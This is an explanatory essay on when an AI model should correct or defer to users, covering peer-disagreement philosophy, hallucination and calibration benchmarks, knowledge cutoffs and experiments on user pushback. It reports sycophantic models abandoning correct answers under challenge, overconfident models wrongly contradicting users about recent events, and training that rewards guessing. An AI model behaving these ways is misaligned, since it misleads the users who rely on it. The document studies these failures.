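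The overconfident assistant believes it is right 99% of the time, when the true figure is 80%. It puts P at 92% and expects to lose only about $3 by correcting the user. If the website is down and phoning the museum would cost $5 in time and trouble, it won't phone. In fact, correcting the user loses about $28 on average and keeping quiet loses about $18, so the call was easily worth making. Overconfidence led the assistant to choose the worst of its options and to underestimate the value of checking.

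The bar depends heavily on the stakes. If a missed error could mean a dangerous dose of medicine and a wrong correction would take the user only a minute to read, Cm might be nineteen times Cw or more, and the bar falls to 5% or lower. The assistant should then raise the matter even though it is probably mistaken, but it should do so as a doubt, because the rule determines only whether to speak, and how firmly to speak should depend on P.

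Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes two doctors who examine a patient whose symptoms fit either of two theories, each calling for a different treatment. One doctor gives theory A a 65% chance and the other gives it 35%. The treatment for A is excruciatingly painful, but at 65% it is clearly the right choice because the patient's life is at stake. Christensen argues that the first doctor cannot admit that the colleague's figure is equally well supported and still order the painful treatment. At 50%, the two treatments would look about equally likely to work, and the pain would be a decisive reason against the treatment for A.

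### Why an irreversible override needs a higher bar

A user who knows better can ignore a spoken correction, but not an override. Suppose the assistant can cancel the group's coach, which nobody could rebook in time, and a mistaken cancellation would lose $400. Increasing the loss from $40 to $400 raises the confidence the assistant needs before acting from 40% to 87%.

Even that is too low, because it compares cancelling with keeping quiet, and the assistant could message the user instead. If a correct message prevents the wasted journey nine times in ten, only $6 of the $60 is still at risk. If a user who knows the museum is open also ignores a mistaken message, cancelling without asking is better only when P is above 400/406, or 98.5%. When the user is right 90% of the time, the assistant could reach 98.5% only if it made no more than about one error in 600 such questions. If half the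 users who were right gave in to the mistaken message and cancelled the coach themselves, the threshold would still be 97%.

The bar is lower when the user can easily undo the action, because Cw shrinks to the nuisance of undoing it, as long as the user notices in time. It is also lower when the assistant can't reach the user and waiting would do serious harm. In both exceptions, the assistant should still tell the user what it did.

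### Whether equals should meet halfway

Philosophers have long argued about the same problem between people. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view. On this view, when someone disagrees with you, your confidence that you are right should equal the chance you would have given yourself, before thinking the question through, of being right in a disagreement of this kind. The formula above calculates that chance when both accuracies are known. The chance is 50% if the other person is a peer, someone you would expect to be right as often as you when the two of you disagree.

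Christensen's best example is a restaurant bill. Five friends agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. One does the sum in his head and gets $43 each, while another gets $45. These two have done this many times, and when they have disagreed, each has been right as often as the other. Neither is unusually tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen concludes that both should treat $43 and $45 as about equally likely. Even if the first diner has been right 99% of the time, that gives him no reason to favor his own answer, because the second has the same record.

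Elga supports the view with an argument about horse races. Two equally good judges watch a long series of races and never learn the official results. If one of them could reasonably be 70% sure of being right in each disagreement, after enough disagreements she could be almost certain that she was the better judge. Elga calls this absurd, because she would have reached that conclusion only by comparing the other judge's verdicts with her own. An assistant could make this mistake on a large scale. If it counts every disagreement as a user's error, it lowers its estimate of u and becomes more confident in the next disagreement, even though nobody has confirmed any of its answers.

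To avoid this, Christensen proposes setting aside the disputed reasoning when judging who is more likely to have made a mistake. An assistant that thinks "the governor is Wolf, so this user must be confusing two offices" is using its disputed belief to dismiss the user's objection. It could instead consider how often users confuse state offices, or how old its own information is.

Judging independently can mean keeping your view rather than splitting the difference. If the second diner had announced that each share was $450, more than the whole bill, the first could have stayed confident that this was wrong, because a share cannot exceed the total and that check is much more reliable than mental arithmetic. High initial confidence isn't enough by itself, however. In another of Christensen's cases, a friend holds one ticket in a million-ticket lottery. You add up the numbers printed on it,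 find that it has lost, and are more than 99.999% sure. Then the friend adds them up and announces a win. Your confidence should drop sharply, because either of you could have made the mistake. The chatbots that denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro were in a similar position. Captures of presidents are very rare, but a user who reports one may well have just read the news.

Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, had already argued that you can reasonably keep your belief when a peer disagrees, if you have in fact judged the evidence correctly and your peer has not. He defines peers as people who know the same evidence and arguments and are equally intelligent, thoughtful and unbiased. One peer can still judge the evidence better than the other on a given occasion, just as one of two equally good chess players can win a game.

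An assistant can't apply this advice only when it is right, because it will also think it is right when it is wrong. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, takes a more moderate position that partly solves this problem. He imagines a mathematician who finds a sound proof of a famous conjecture, but whose colleagues all check it independently and reject it. The mathematician should become less certain, even though the proof is sound, because nobody can be sure they have reasoned correctly.

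But Kelly still denies that opinions alone determine what to believe. Suppose two peers study the same evidence, which makes a hypothesis unlikely. One gives it a 20% chance, as the evidence warrants, and the other gives it 80%. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, whatever the evidence supports. Kelly thinks the one who misread the evidence should move further. He compares opinions to litmus paper because both are evidence only because they tend to match the truth. He sees no reason to count only opinions and ignore the rest of the evidence, so his total evidence view weighs both. Opinions gain influence as more peers give theirs, and with enough peers they can outweigh the original evidence almost entirely.

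The dispute remains open. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* argues against Kelly that something close to equal weight must be correct. *More Hope for Conciliationism* explains that the puzzle is hard to escape because you seem to ignore part of your evidence whether you revise your belief or keep it.

How an assistant should handle a disagreement depends on what evidence it has. Even Kelly accepts equal weight when the opinions of peers are the only evidence, as with two equally reliable thermometers that read 68 and 72 degrees. An assistant that recalls "Wolf" without any source, facing a user who remembers "Shapiro", has little more than two conflicting memories, so it should rely on its own track record and the user's. If the user then pastes in a news report, the assistant should read and assess it instead of recalculating the odds from general accuracy.

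### Who knows more about what

Users and assistants are seldom peers in Kelly's sense, because they rarely have the same evidence. A user who mentions that her office closes at four on Fridays knows this from going there, while the assistant can at best guess from how offices generally work. In Christensen's example, if you vividly remember eating bacon and eggs for breakfast, a friend's suspicion that you had cereal gives you almost no reason to doubt your memory. The assistant is in the friend's position in most conversations about the user's own life or workplace.

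The user has the advantage on recent local events for a different reason, which is that the assistant's knowledge may be out of date. Suppose half the holders of a certain kind of office have been replaced since the assistant's knowledge cutoff. If the assistant always names the old holder, it is right about half the time, however accurate it is on other facts. When a is 50%, the formula reduces to P = 1 − u, so the assistant's chance of being right equals the user's chance of being wrong. If the user is right 98% of the time, the assistant has a 2% chance of being right when they disagree.

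The user's advantage does not extend to every subject. Elga rates advisers separately on each subject, so someone can be your equal at arithmetic but not at ethics. Being close to a subject can also distort judgement, as in Christensen's example of a parent who is sure her child is the best violinist in the school. An assistant should give great weight to a shop owner's word on last month's sales, but less to her certainty that next year will be better.

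When one side has information the other lacks, it helps to consider what the other would think if they had it too. Elga imagines relying on a weather forecaster who gives a 5% chance of rain but doesn't know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. You should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt her 5%. An assistant can do something similar by asking the user how they know. An answer of "I work there" calls for a very different value of u than "I think I read it somewhere."

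An outdated assistant could also go wrong by applying Elga's account. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and many connected questions. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of the connected questions, so she does not count Beth as a peer on abortion, even when she sets aside her own reasoning about it. Elga uses this to explain why the equal weight view does not force people to abandon all their convictions. But suppose a user mentions a new governor, a recent election and a law passed last spring. An assistant whose training text ends before these events could count them as three mistakes and rate the user as unreliable on current affairs. All three disagreements have the same cause, the training cutoff, so they should make the assistant doubt itself instead.

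### When deference goes too far

An assistant could avoid nearly all wrong corrections by always accepting the user's word. But on subjects where users are right 60% of the time and the assistant 90%, it would then endorse the wrong answer 40% of the time. Its agreement would also give users no evidence that they are right. When a user who is right 98% of the time and an assistant that is right 90% of the time independently give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, that answer has a 99.8% chance of being correct. If the assistant always agrees, the chance stays at 98%.

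It is harder to say how far to defer to someone who does know better. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) argues that an authority's belief should replace your own reasons on the matter, not just be added to them. On this view, you should treat someone as an authority if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out yourself.

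The main support for this is the philosopher Joseph Raz's argument from track records, which Lackey (2018) quotes and then criticises in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. Suppose you know that an authority is right more often than you, but you only give its verdict some extra weight when making up your own mind. You will sometimes still go with your own view, and in those cases you will err at your own higher rate. You can match the authority's record only by always following it. Zagzebski adds a comparison with guessing games. If a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one otherwise, people tend to guess green 75% of the time, which makes them right about 62.5% of the time. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time.

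Lackey replies that you could always follow an authority without discarding your own reasons, by letting the authority's word outweigh them. And some policies would do better than always following the authority, such as following it unless its claim is highly doubtful. You need background knowledge to notice that a claim is doubtful, and you also need it when two authorities contradict each other, but replacement would set that knowledge aside. Lackey concludes that experts are best treated as advisers, whose word is strong evidence to weigh with everything else, much as a jury weighs expert witnesses. *Expertise and Authority* (2019) defends a version of the authority view against these criticisms.

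Whether the user's word replaces the assistant's own reasons or is added to them affects when the assistant should check. In the museum example, suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time and the user 98%. Under either approach, the assistant should accept that the museum is probably open. If the user's word replaces the assistant's reasons, the assistant gives itself a 2% chance of being right, and a check is worth at most $1.20. If the assistant also weighs its own belief, the chance is 16% and a check is worth up to about $9. The $5 phone call is worth making only on the second calculation, which uses everything the assistant knows.

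Replacement makes more sense when the authority has already considered your evidence. Constantin and Grundmann defend a limited version of it in *Epistemic Authority*, on the grounds that an authority's belief typically gives a layperson reason to think it comes from a better assessment of the layperson's own evidence. A user who knows her workplace well has probably considered anything the assistant could guess about it, but she hasn't considered a notice the assistant found on the company's website a minute ago, so the assistant should mention it.

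In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that people should generally defer to an AI system that outperforms them and has a proven record. They should hold back when the question lies outside the area where the system has proved itself, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, an equally reliable authority disagrees, or they have reasons that the system probably did not consider. The same conditions apply equally well when an assistant is deciding whether to defer to a user. An assistant should normally accept an accountant's word about her own firm's books. It should hold back when she is guessing at a drug dose, when she has already misread the same spreadsheet twice, when the firm's auditor disagrees, or when the assistant has found a transaction that she hasn't seen.

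Lackey's adviser model also bears on how an assistant should word a correction. In one of her examples, an oncologist, Matilda, tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. The diagnosis is correct, but Matilda heard it only in a brief word with a colleague and has not seen the scans. Lackey argues that Matilda should not state the diagnosis flatly, even if she knows it is true, because an expert who states something flatly must be able to answer questions about it. An assistant that has only an unsourced memory of Wolf as governor is in a weaker position than Matilda, since its information may also be out of date. It can tell the user what it remembers and roughly when its information ends, but it has no basis for flatly telling them they are wrong.

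## Tests of what models get wrong and how sure they are

How likely an assistant is to be right in a disagreement depends partly on how often it is right in general. A useful test of this has to distinguish false answers from admissions of ignorance. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a test for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The current version, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. Each model answers them once, in its own words, without web search or any other tool.

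The test measures accuracy, net score and hallucination rate. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 30, its accuracy is 60% and its net score is 60 − 10 = 50. Its hallucination rate is 25%, because it gave a false answer to 10 of the 40 questions it did not get right. A partly right answer would count among those 40 questions but not among the 10 false answers.

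A hallucination rate of 59% therefore doesn't mean that 59% of a model's answers are false. The table converts published rates into approximate counts per 100 questions. The rates come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a leaderboard from shortly before the release of Claude Fable 5.2, and from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which used the earlier version of the test. Results from the two versions are not comparable.

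| Model (developer) | Version | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Right, as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Current | 59 | 5 | 36 | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Current | 68 | 22 | 10 | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Earlier | 50 | 8 | 42 | 86% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Earlier | 63 | 19 | 18 | 77% |

Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model on that leaderboard, but it gave more than four times as many false answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. The last column matters most for disagreements, because an assistant that answers "I don't know" isn't contradicting anyone. Argon's net score of 42 was close to Astra's 43 because Argon guessed less, though it answered fewer questions correctly.

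OpenAI's newer models still guess often. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*). Only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of just 4% on the current version of the test. A low rate is not enough by itself, since a model that declined every question would score zero. On the earlier version, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

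These results are much better than those of a year earlier. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that when the test was new, in late 2025, only four of 40 models got more answers right than wrong. The best net score was then 13, and by September 2026 the best on that version was 44. Some of the gain comes from models knowing more rather than guessing less. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that the newer model's accuracy is 8 points higher and its hallucination rate is 54%, down from 60%. Together, these changes cut false answers from about 28 to 20 per 100 questions. The extra knowledge alone would have cut them to about 23.

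The questions are also harder than most questions people ask. For the current version, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that models already mostly answered correctly, so the counts in the table overstate how often a model will be wrong about simple facts such as the capital of France.

Developers' own figures can differ widely from those of outside testers. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company then changed. OpenAI told the magazine that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. A change of that size could nearly double a 4.2% rate or bring it close to zero. Artificial Analysis put the same model's rate at 51%. The two figures need not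 conflict, because the rate depends on which questions are asked and what the tester divides by. As a share of all questions, Astra's 51% becomes 19%, and easier questions would lower it further.

### Why a penalty changes when it pays to guess

Kalai and colleagues blame much of this guessing on tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance. They looked at ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave any such credit.

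Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Say that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence above which the tester wants the model to answer. A model with a chance p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below it, so answering pays only above the chosen confidence.

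| Answer only above | Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score for an answer that is 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | +0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | +0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −1.0 |
| 99% | 99 | −19 |

The penalty is equivalent to the cost rule for corrections. If t is that rule's threshold, Cw/(Cw + Cm), then the penalty, t/(1 − t), equals Cw/Cm, the loss from a wrong correction divided by the loss from a missed one. In the museum example, the losses were $40 and $60, so the penalty would be two-thirds of a point. Cancelling the coach without asking needed 98.5% confidence, which corresponds to a penalty of about 67 points.

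The net score in AA-Omniscience subtracts 1 point for a wrong answer, so it rewards answering whenever the model is more than 50% sure. This is far stricter than ordinary grading, but a model trained to maximise the score would still cancel the coach much too readily.

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use, so Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in each question. A model could then answer a quiz question when it is 50% confident, but decline the same question when a mistake would do serious harm. They also want these thresholds added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate test of honesty has little influence if all the others still reward guessing.

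Penalties work only if the model can tell how likely it is to be right. A model might be 95% sure of some answers when only 75% of them are right. On a test with a 90% threshold, it would expect to gain half a point per answer but would lose 1.5 points on average. It would score higher by not answering, but it can't tell this from its own estimate.

### Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy

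Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The usual method groups the model's answers by confidence, finds the gap in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The following example uses an invented model that has answered 1,000 questions.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 110 | 55% | 5 points |
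| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 500 | 425 | 85% | 10 points |

The calibration error is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 points.

A model can have a low calibration error even when its confidence scores are not useful. This model got 745 answers right, so if it had reported 74.5% confidence every time, its calibration error would have been zero. But the scores would not have distinguished the safer answers from the riskier ones.

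The average can also hide the gap between confidence and accuracy at the top of the scale, where it matters most for wrong corrections. Suppose this model is 95% sure of its answer to a question with two possible answers, and a user who is right 90% of the time disagrees. The model would estimate a 68% chance that it was right. But answers it gives with that confidence are right only 85% of the time, so the true chance is 39%. The 10-point error leads the model to conclude that it is probably right when it is probably wrong.

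### What training does to calibration

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text, tends to make the model's probabilities accurate. The loss for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. If the model gives 95% to continuations that are right 85% of the time, its average loss is about 0.49. Giving them 85% would lower the loss to 0.42, so training pushes the probability down towards the true frequency. Kalai and colleagues use a general version of this argument to explain why a model that has had only pretraining can be well calibrated and still make false statements.

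When developers later train a model by rewarding it for answers that people prefer, the reward does not require the model's probabilities to match how often it is right. In OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, the calibration error on multiple-choice questions was 0.7 points after basic training and 7.4 points after the later training. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the measurement covers the probabilities it gave to the answers A to D, which can differ from the confidence it would state to a user.

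Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) give a smaller example in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* They prompted two versions of OLMo 2, an openly published model, to name the current year. After basic training, the models gave their preferred year a probability of about 6%. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example conversations, that rose to between 50% and 60%. The answer also improved, from years between 2011 and 2016 to 2023, when the training data ended. For someone using either model in 2026, though, 2023 is still wrong, and the model gives it with more confidence than it gave the earlier years.

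Training a model to reason step by step commonly rewards only a correct final answer, which creates the same incentive as an ordinary exam. If a model estimates that one candidate answer is 70% likely to be correct and another 30%, it maximizes its expected reward by always giving the first. Enough of this training will push the probability of producing that answer towards 100%, although it is still right only 70% of the time. If a developer uses that probability as a measure of confidence, it will be far too high. Some of the remedies tested in trials add a reward term for honest confidence.

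Reasoning removes some errors. Kalai and colleagues found that one model could not count the Ds in DEEPSEEK when it answered directly, but a related model trained to reason spelled the word out and counted correctly. Reasoning helps less when the model never learned the fact, because thinking for longer cannot recover, for example, a birthday that was not in the training text. In Artificial Analysis' results on the earlier test, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at its "high" reasoning setting and 43 at both the next setting up and the highest.

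Calibration can also get worse without any change in the model. On the day its training data end, a model might be 95% sure who holds each of 100 public offices and be correct for 95 of them. If 30 of the offices change hands over the next two years, it will be correct for roughly two-thirds of the 100 and still be 95% sure of each.

### Why knowledge thins out before the cutoff

Developers usually publish a single cutoff date, but models often know much less about the last months or years before it than about earlier periods. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives May 2026 as the cutoff for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, so the model may know much less about events in April 2026 than about those of 2020.

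One reason is that people go on writing about events long after they happen. Tom Wolf was governor of Pennsylvania for eight years before Josh Shapiro took over in January 2023. The training data of a model with a March 2023 cutoff would include eight years of articles about Governor Wolf and two months about Governor Shapiro. Kalai and colleagues' work on birthdays suggests that a model learns a fact badly if it seldom appears in the training data. So this model might still name Wolf as governor, even though its cutoff comes after the change.

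The mix of training text makes the problem worse. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often "In [year]" appears for each year in OLMo 2's training text. The most frequent year was 2008 in the main stage of basic training and 2010 in the second, though the text ran to 2023. *LLMLagBench* cites earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, who traced the mismatch between models' apparent and true cutoffs to outdated pages in Common Crawl, a large public web archive, and to failures in removing duplicates. The Cheng group's method estimates a model's cutoff by finding the date whose text the model predicts best. Van Adrichem and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with data up to December 2023, and got May 2019. Across 13 models, the method's estimates missed the true cutoff by an average of 2.7 years.

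*LLMLagBench* measures the thinning with questions about the news. Its developers collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from them. They kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered before the event, such as who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. They told each model to write "I don't know" if it did not know, and a second model scored each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matched the correct one. An algorithm then looked for dates at which the average score dropped.

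Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025 with a stated cutoff of January 2025, had two such drops.

| Date of the event | Average score (out of 2) | Share of questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2023 | 1.25 | 29% |
| February 2023 to December 2024 | 0.93 | 47% |
| After December 2024 | 0.05 | 95% |

The second drop fits the stated cutoff, but the decline started nearly two years earlier. The benchmark's developers suggest that the model was trained mainly on text up to early 2023, then on a smaller amount of newer text.

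In the results, the scores of five models from Anthropic, Google, Mistral and Moonshot first drop within a week of each other in February 2023. Four companies are unlikely to have stopped collecting text in the same week. They may instead have relied on a common source of web text, or the benchmark's questions may get harder at that point. xAI's Grok 4 kept a high score until late 2024, which suggests that harder questions aren't the whole explanation.

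Thin or outdated knowledge can lead a model to a wrong answer even when nobody asks about dates. The benchmark's developers asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. The European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024, several months after the model's probable knowledge cutoff. The model relied on older, less protective American standards and expressed no doubt that they were current. A worker who had read the new rule would have been right to object.

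### Why models misstate their own cutoff

An assistant could guard against this kind of error by doubting its beliefs about anything near or after its cutoff, but it would need to know its cutoff date. *LLMLagBench* found models making large mistakes about that date.

| Model | Cutoff the model gives | Cutoff the developer gives | Cutoff the test detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | November 2023 | November 2024 | Late 2024 |
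| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 |

A model has no record of its own training, so its answer about the cutoff comes from patterns in text, and most text about language models' cutoffs describes models that already existed. September 2021 was the widely publicised cutoff of early versions of ChatGPT, so GPT-OSS-120B may have picked up the date from writing about them. The benchmark's developers suggest that OpenAI may instead have trained the model to be cautious about what it knows, or that the model may be bad at judging the extent of its training data.

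The confusion is worse because a model's knowledge includes fewer and fewer facts about each successive month. Even if the model could survey that knowledge, it would find no sharp cutoff.

Stating an early cutoff doesn't make a model cautious. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% of questions about events after September 2023, even though it gave its own cutoff as two years earlier. Its average score on those questions was 0.19 out of 2. Smaller models may be less cautious. After their last detected drops, the larger of two Google Gemma 3 models declined 46% of questions and the smaller one declined 13%.

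The tested models all date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models have later cutoffs, and developers may have trained them to report those dates correctly. Even with more accurate reporting, their training data would still contain little about the period just before the cutoff.

### Two notions of the current year

Developers can also tell an assistant today's date in its instructions, so that it can work out how old its knowledge is. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that language models have two separate notions of the current year, so giving the date may fix less than it seems to.

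Given "In 1960 there", a model will probably continue with "was", but given "In 2040 there", it will favour "will". The researchers tried successive years and recorded the first for which the present and future forms (is, are, will) were together more likely than the past forms (was, were), which they call the associative current year. In 13 models that had had only basic training, it was on average within about ten months of the true end of the training data. The result also held under 18 other wordings.

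This notion comes from pretraining. OLMo 2 was trained in two stages, first on general web text and then on a smaller, curated collection. Between the stages, the smaller model's associative year moved from 2021 to 2023, and the larger model's moved from 2022 to 2024. Counting which verb tenses accompany each year in the two sets of text showed a similar shift.

The second notion, which the researchers call the declarative current year, is the year the model names when asked. After basic training, OLMo 2's answer varied with the wording of the question. It named 2023 every time only after fine-tuning on example conversations.

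The two notions also work differently inside the model. To trace the first, the researchers took the internal activity produced by a year such as 2040 and inserted it while the model was processing a sentence about 1960. The model then chose its verb as if the sentence were about 2040. This worked reliably at one place in the sentence, the end of the year, and through most of the model's layers, similar to earlier findings on recalled facts. The researchers found no consistent pathway for the declarative year.

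Changing a model's declarative year has little effect on its associative year, and vice versa. Across 351 target years, an instruction stating the year changed the declarative year in 94.6% of attempts but the associative year in only 1.7%. Fine-tuning on conversations with altered years brought the associative year to the target in only one of eight models. Direct edits to the model's parameters could move the associative year to within six years of the target, but they barely changed the declarative year.

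So an assistant can correctly state that it is December 2026 while still using verb tenses as if it were 2024. It might describe a 2025 election as a future event or find a user's account of that election implausible. People have reported chatbots disputing true statements about recent events. The study measures verb tenses and named years, so it is a reasonable guess, but not a finding, that the same error leads assistants to dispute users' news. Its 13 models are also small, with at most 20 billion parameters, and the largest current models may behave differently.

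### From wrong answers to wrong corrections

None of these tests includes a user who knows the answer, so they cannot show how often a model would contradict one. For example, GPT-6 Astra got about 19 of every 100 questions wrong on the earlier AA-Omniscience test. If users who knew the answers had stated them first on those questions, it might have contradicted all 19 users or none.

When users bring up their own work or this week's news, an assistant may be wrong in a larger share of disagreements than a general test would suggest. A search tool could lower that share, but AA-Omniscience does not let models use one.

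An assistant can sometimes wrongly correct a user even when it has no alternative answer. If a user asks who sponsored a law that Pennsylvania passed last month, the assistant may admit that it doesn't know, which all of these tests count as good behaviour. But if the user asks for help with a letter about that law, the assistant may infer that the law doesn't exist because it has no record of it, and tell the user so.

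## Experiments in which the user is right and the model is wrong

An assistant may still believe that Tom Wolf is governor of Pennsylvania when a user says it is Josh Shapiro. To test how the assistant responds to this kind of correction, an experimenter starts with a wrong answer, has a scripted user supply the right one, and counts how often the model accepts it.

Experimenters can collect natural errors by asking a model many questions and keeping those it gets wrong, or they can plant errors by writing a false answer into the conversation as if the model had given it. A model that can subtract will easily drop a planted claim that 18 − 12 = 5, because it can redo the calculation. A model that names the wrong governor on its own may not have the right name in memory, and would then have to rely on the user. Natural errors are therefore closer to the letter-writer's case than planted ones.

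The experimenter also needs cases in which the user is wrong. Suppose a model accepts a share h of right corrections and a share f of false ones. If users are right in half of all disagreements, and the model otherwise keeps its answer, it ends up with the right answer in

(h + 1 − f) / 2

of them. A model that always gives way scores 50%, and so does one that never does. Training a model to resist false corrections lowers f, but may also lower h.

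Most experiments on pushback measure only f, because their scripted user is always wrong. A recent example is a report on climate questions by University College London and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, released at the COP31 conference (Global Issues, *AI gets climate science right*, 2026). The models answered about 90% of neutral questions correctly (Kitson, *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, 2026). The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models by disagreeing, posing as an expert and citing made-up evidence. All 15 models gave up a significant share of their correct answers, most of them at the first objection (Illingworth, *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, 2026).

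Illingworth also points out that the report doesn't give results by model for this experiment. Illingworth's own small test of three chatbots had a milder result. In 27 conversations, no chatbot changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini kept calling the claim false in every reply. The free version of ChatGPT stopped calling it false in five of its nine conversations, four of them after Illingworth claimed to be a climate scientist.

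It is therefore easy to get at least some models to give way to a user who offers no support for a claim. The same willingness to give way would have helped any user who was right, but a test in which every user is wrong cannot measure that benefit.

### Telling a model it is wrong without giving the answer

Tran tested both correct and false user claims on the same 200 trivia questions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, first answered the questions and got 119 right and 81 wrong. Tran then continued each conversation in several ways. In the last two rows of the table, the user named the right answer in the first column of results and a false one in the second.

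| User's follow-up | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Says the answer is wrong, names no other | 12 | 71 |
| Names another answer | 57 | 77 |
| Says the answer is wrong and names another | 65 | 30 |

A bare objection corrected 15% of the model's wrong answers but made 60% of its right ones wrong, cutting its accuracy from about 60% to 30%. Part of the reason is that any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a change to a wrong answer helps only if the model can find the right one, which this model mostly couldn't. When Tran kept asking the same question, only three of the 81 errors had been corrected by the tenth turn. Naming the right answer at the third turn corrected 75% to 95% of the errors, depending on the wording. Tran concludes that a bare objection makes the model's answers unstable without moving them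 toward any particular answer.

An objection can be a good reason for doubt without being a good reason to switch. Suppose a model gives its answer a 60% chance of being right and its next-best candidate 10%, and that users object four times as often to wrong answers as to right ones. After an objection, the chances become

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 4) ≈ 27% for the first answer

(0.1 × 4) / (0.6 + 0.4 × 4) ≈ 18% for the next-best

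The model should now think it is probably wrong, but its original answer is still its best guess. It should say it is unsure, look up the answer, or ask the user for theirs. Questions with only two possible answers are different because "you're wrong" also tells the model which answer the user believes.

In the rows with a named answer, Qwen2.5-7B could barely tell true corrections from false ones when the user simply stated an answer. It adopted 70% of the user's right answers and gave up 65% of its own correct answers for false ones. By the formula above, it would end up right in about 53% of disagreements, hardly better than chance. When the user also said that the model was wrong, it adopted 80% of the right answers and gave up 25% of its own correct ones, for a score of about 78%. It isn't obvious why an explicit challenge should make the model better at telling true corrections from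 false ones.

Other models did better. The larger Phi-4 answered about 140 of the same 200 questions correctly. It corrected 50 of its roughly 60 errors when given the right answer and abandoned only 8 of its correct answers when given a false one, so its score is about 89%. All the models Tran tested are small by current standards, and the largest commercial ones may behave differently.

Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence was a poor guide to which corrections it should accept. On average, it fell by 10 points when the user agreed with the answer, by 15 when the user supplied the right answer and by 17 when the user argued for a false one. Instructing the model to defer to the user whenever its stated confidence dropped would make it defer far too often.

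Tran also tested giving models evidence from documents instead of having a user state the answer. Across four models, adding one retrieved sentence that contained the right answer corrected 67% to 76% of the errors that remained after the question was repeated. The best-matching sentence without the answer corrected at most 12%, or 16% under a different scoring method. With such sentences added, one model also lost up to 70% of its correct answers. An assistant that responds to an objection by running a search can therefore become less accurate if the search returns something relevant that doesn't settle the point.

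### Separating stubbornness from knowledge

A model may keep its answer when a user objects because it tends to keep any answer, or because it has learned the correct one. In *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals*, Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026) propose using planted answers to tell these cases apart. They write a multiple-choice answer into the conversation as the model's own, have the user argue for a different one, and record the model's reply. They repeat this for every possible pairing of planted answer and user's answer.

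Call the planted answer F, the user's answer R, the model's next answer S and the true answer T. The index they call "defer to truth" is the share of right corrections that the model accepts, which is h in the formula above:

defer to truth = P(S = R, given that R = T)

For stubbornness, they take two answers, x and y, and run the conversation both ways round:

stubbornness for the pair = the smaller of P(S = x, given F = x and R = y) and P(S = y, given F = y and R = x)

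The overall index is the average over all pairs. Taking the smaller figure for each pair removes the effect of knowledge. If a model has learned that x is right, it will keep x when the experimenter plants x but drop y when the experimenter plants y, so its stubbornness for that pair is 0. A model scores 1 only if it always keeps the answer planted as its own. A matching sycophancy index takes the smaller of the two rates at which the model switches to the user's answer.

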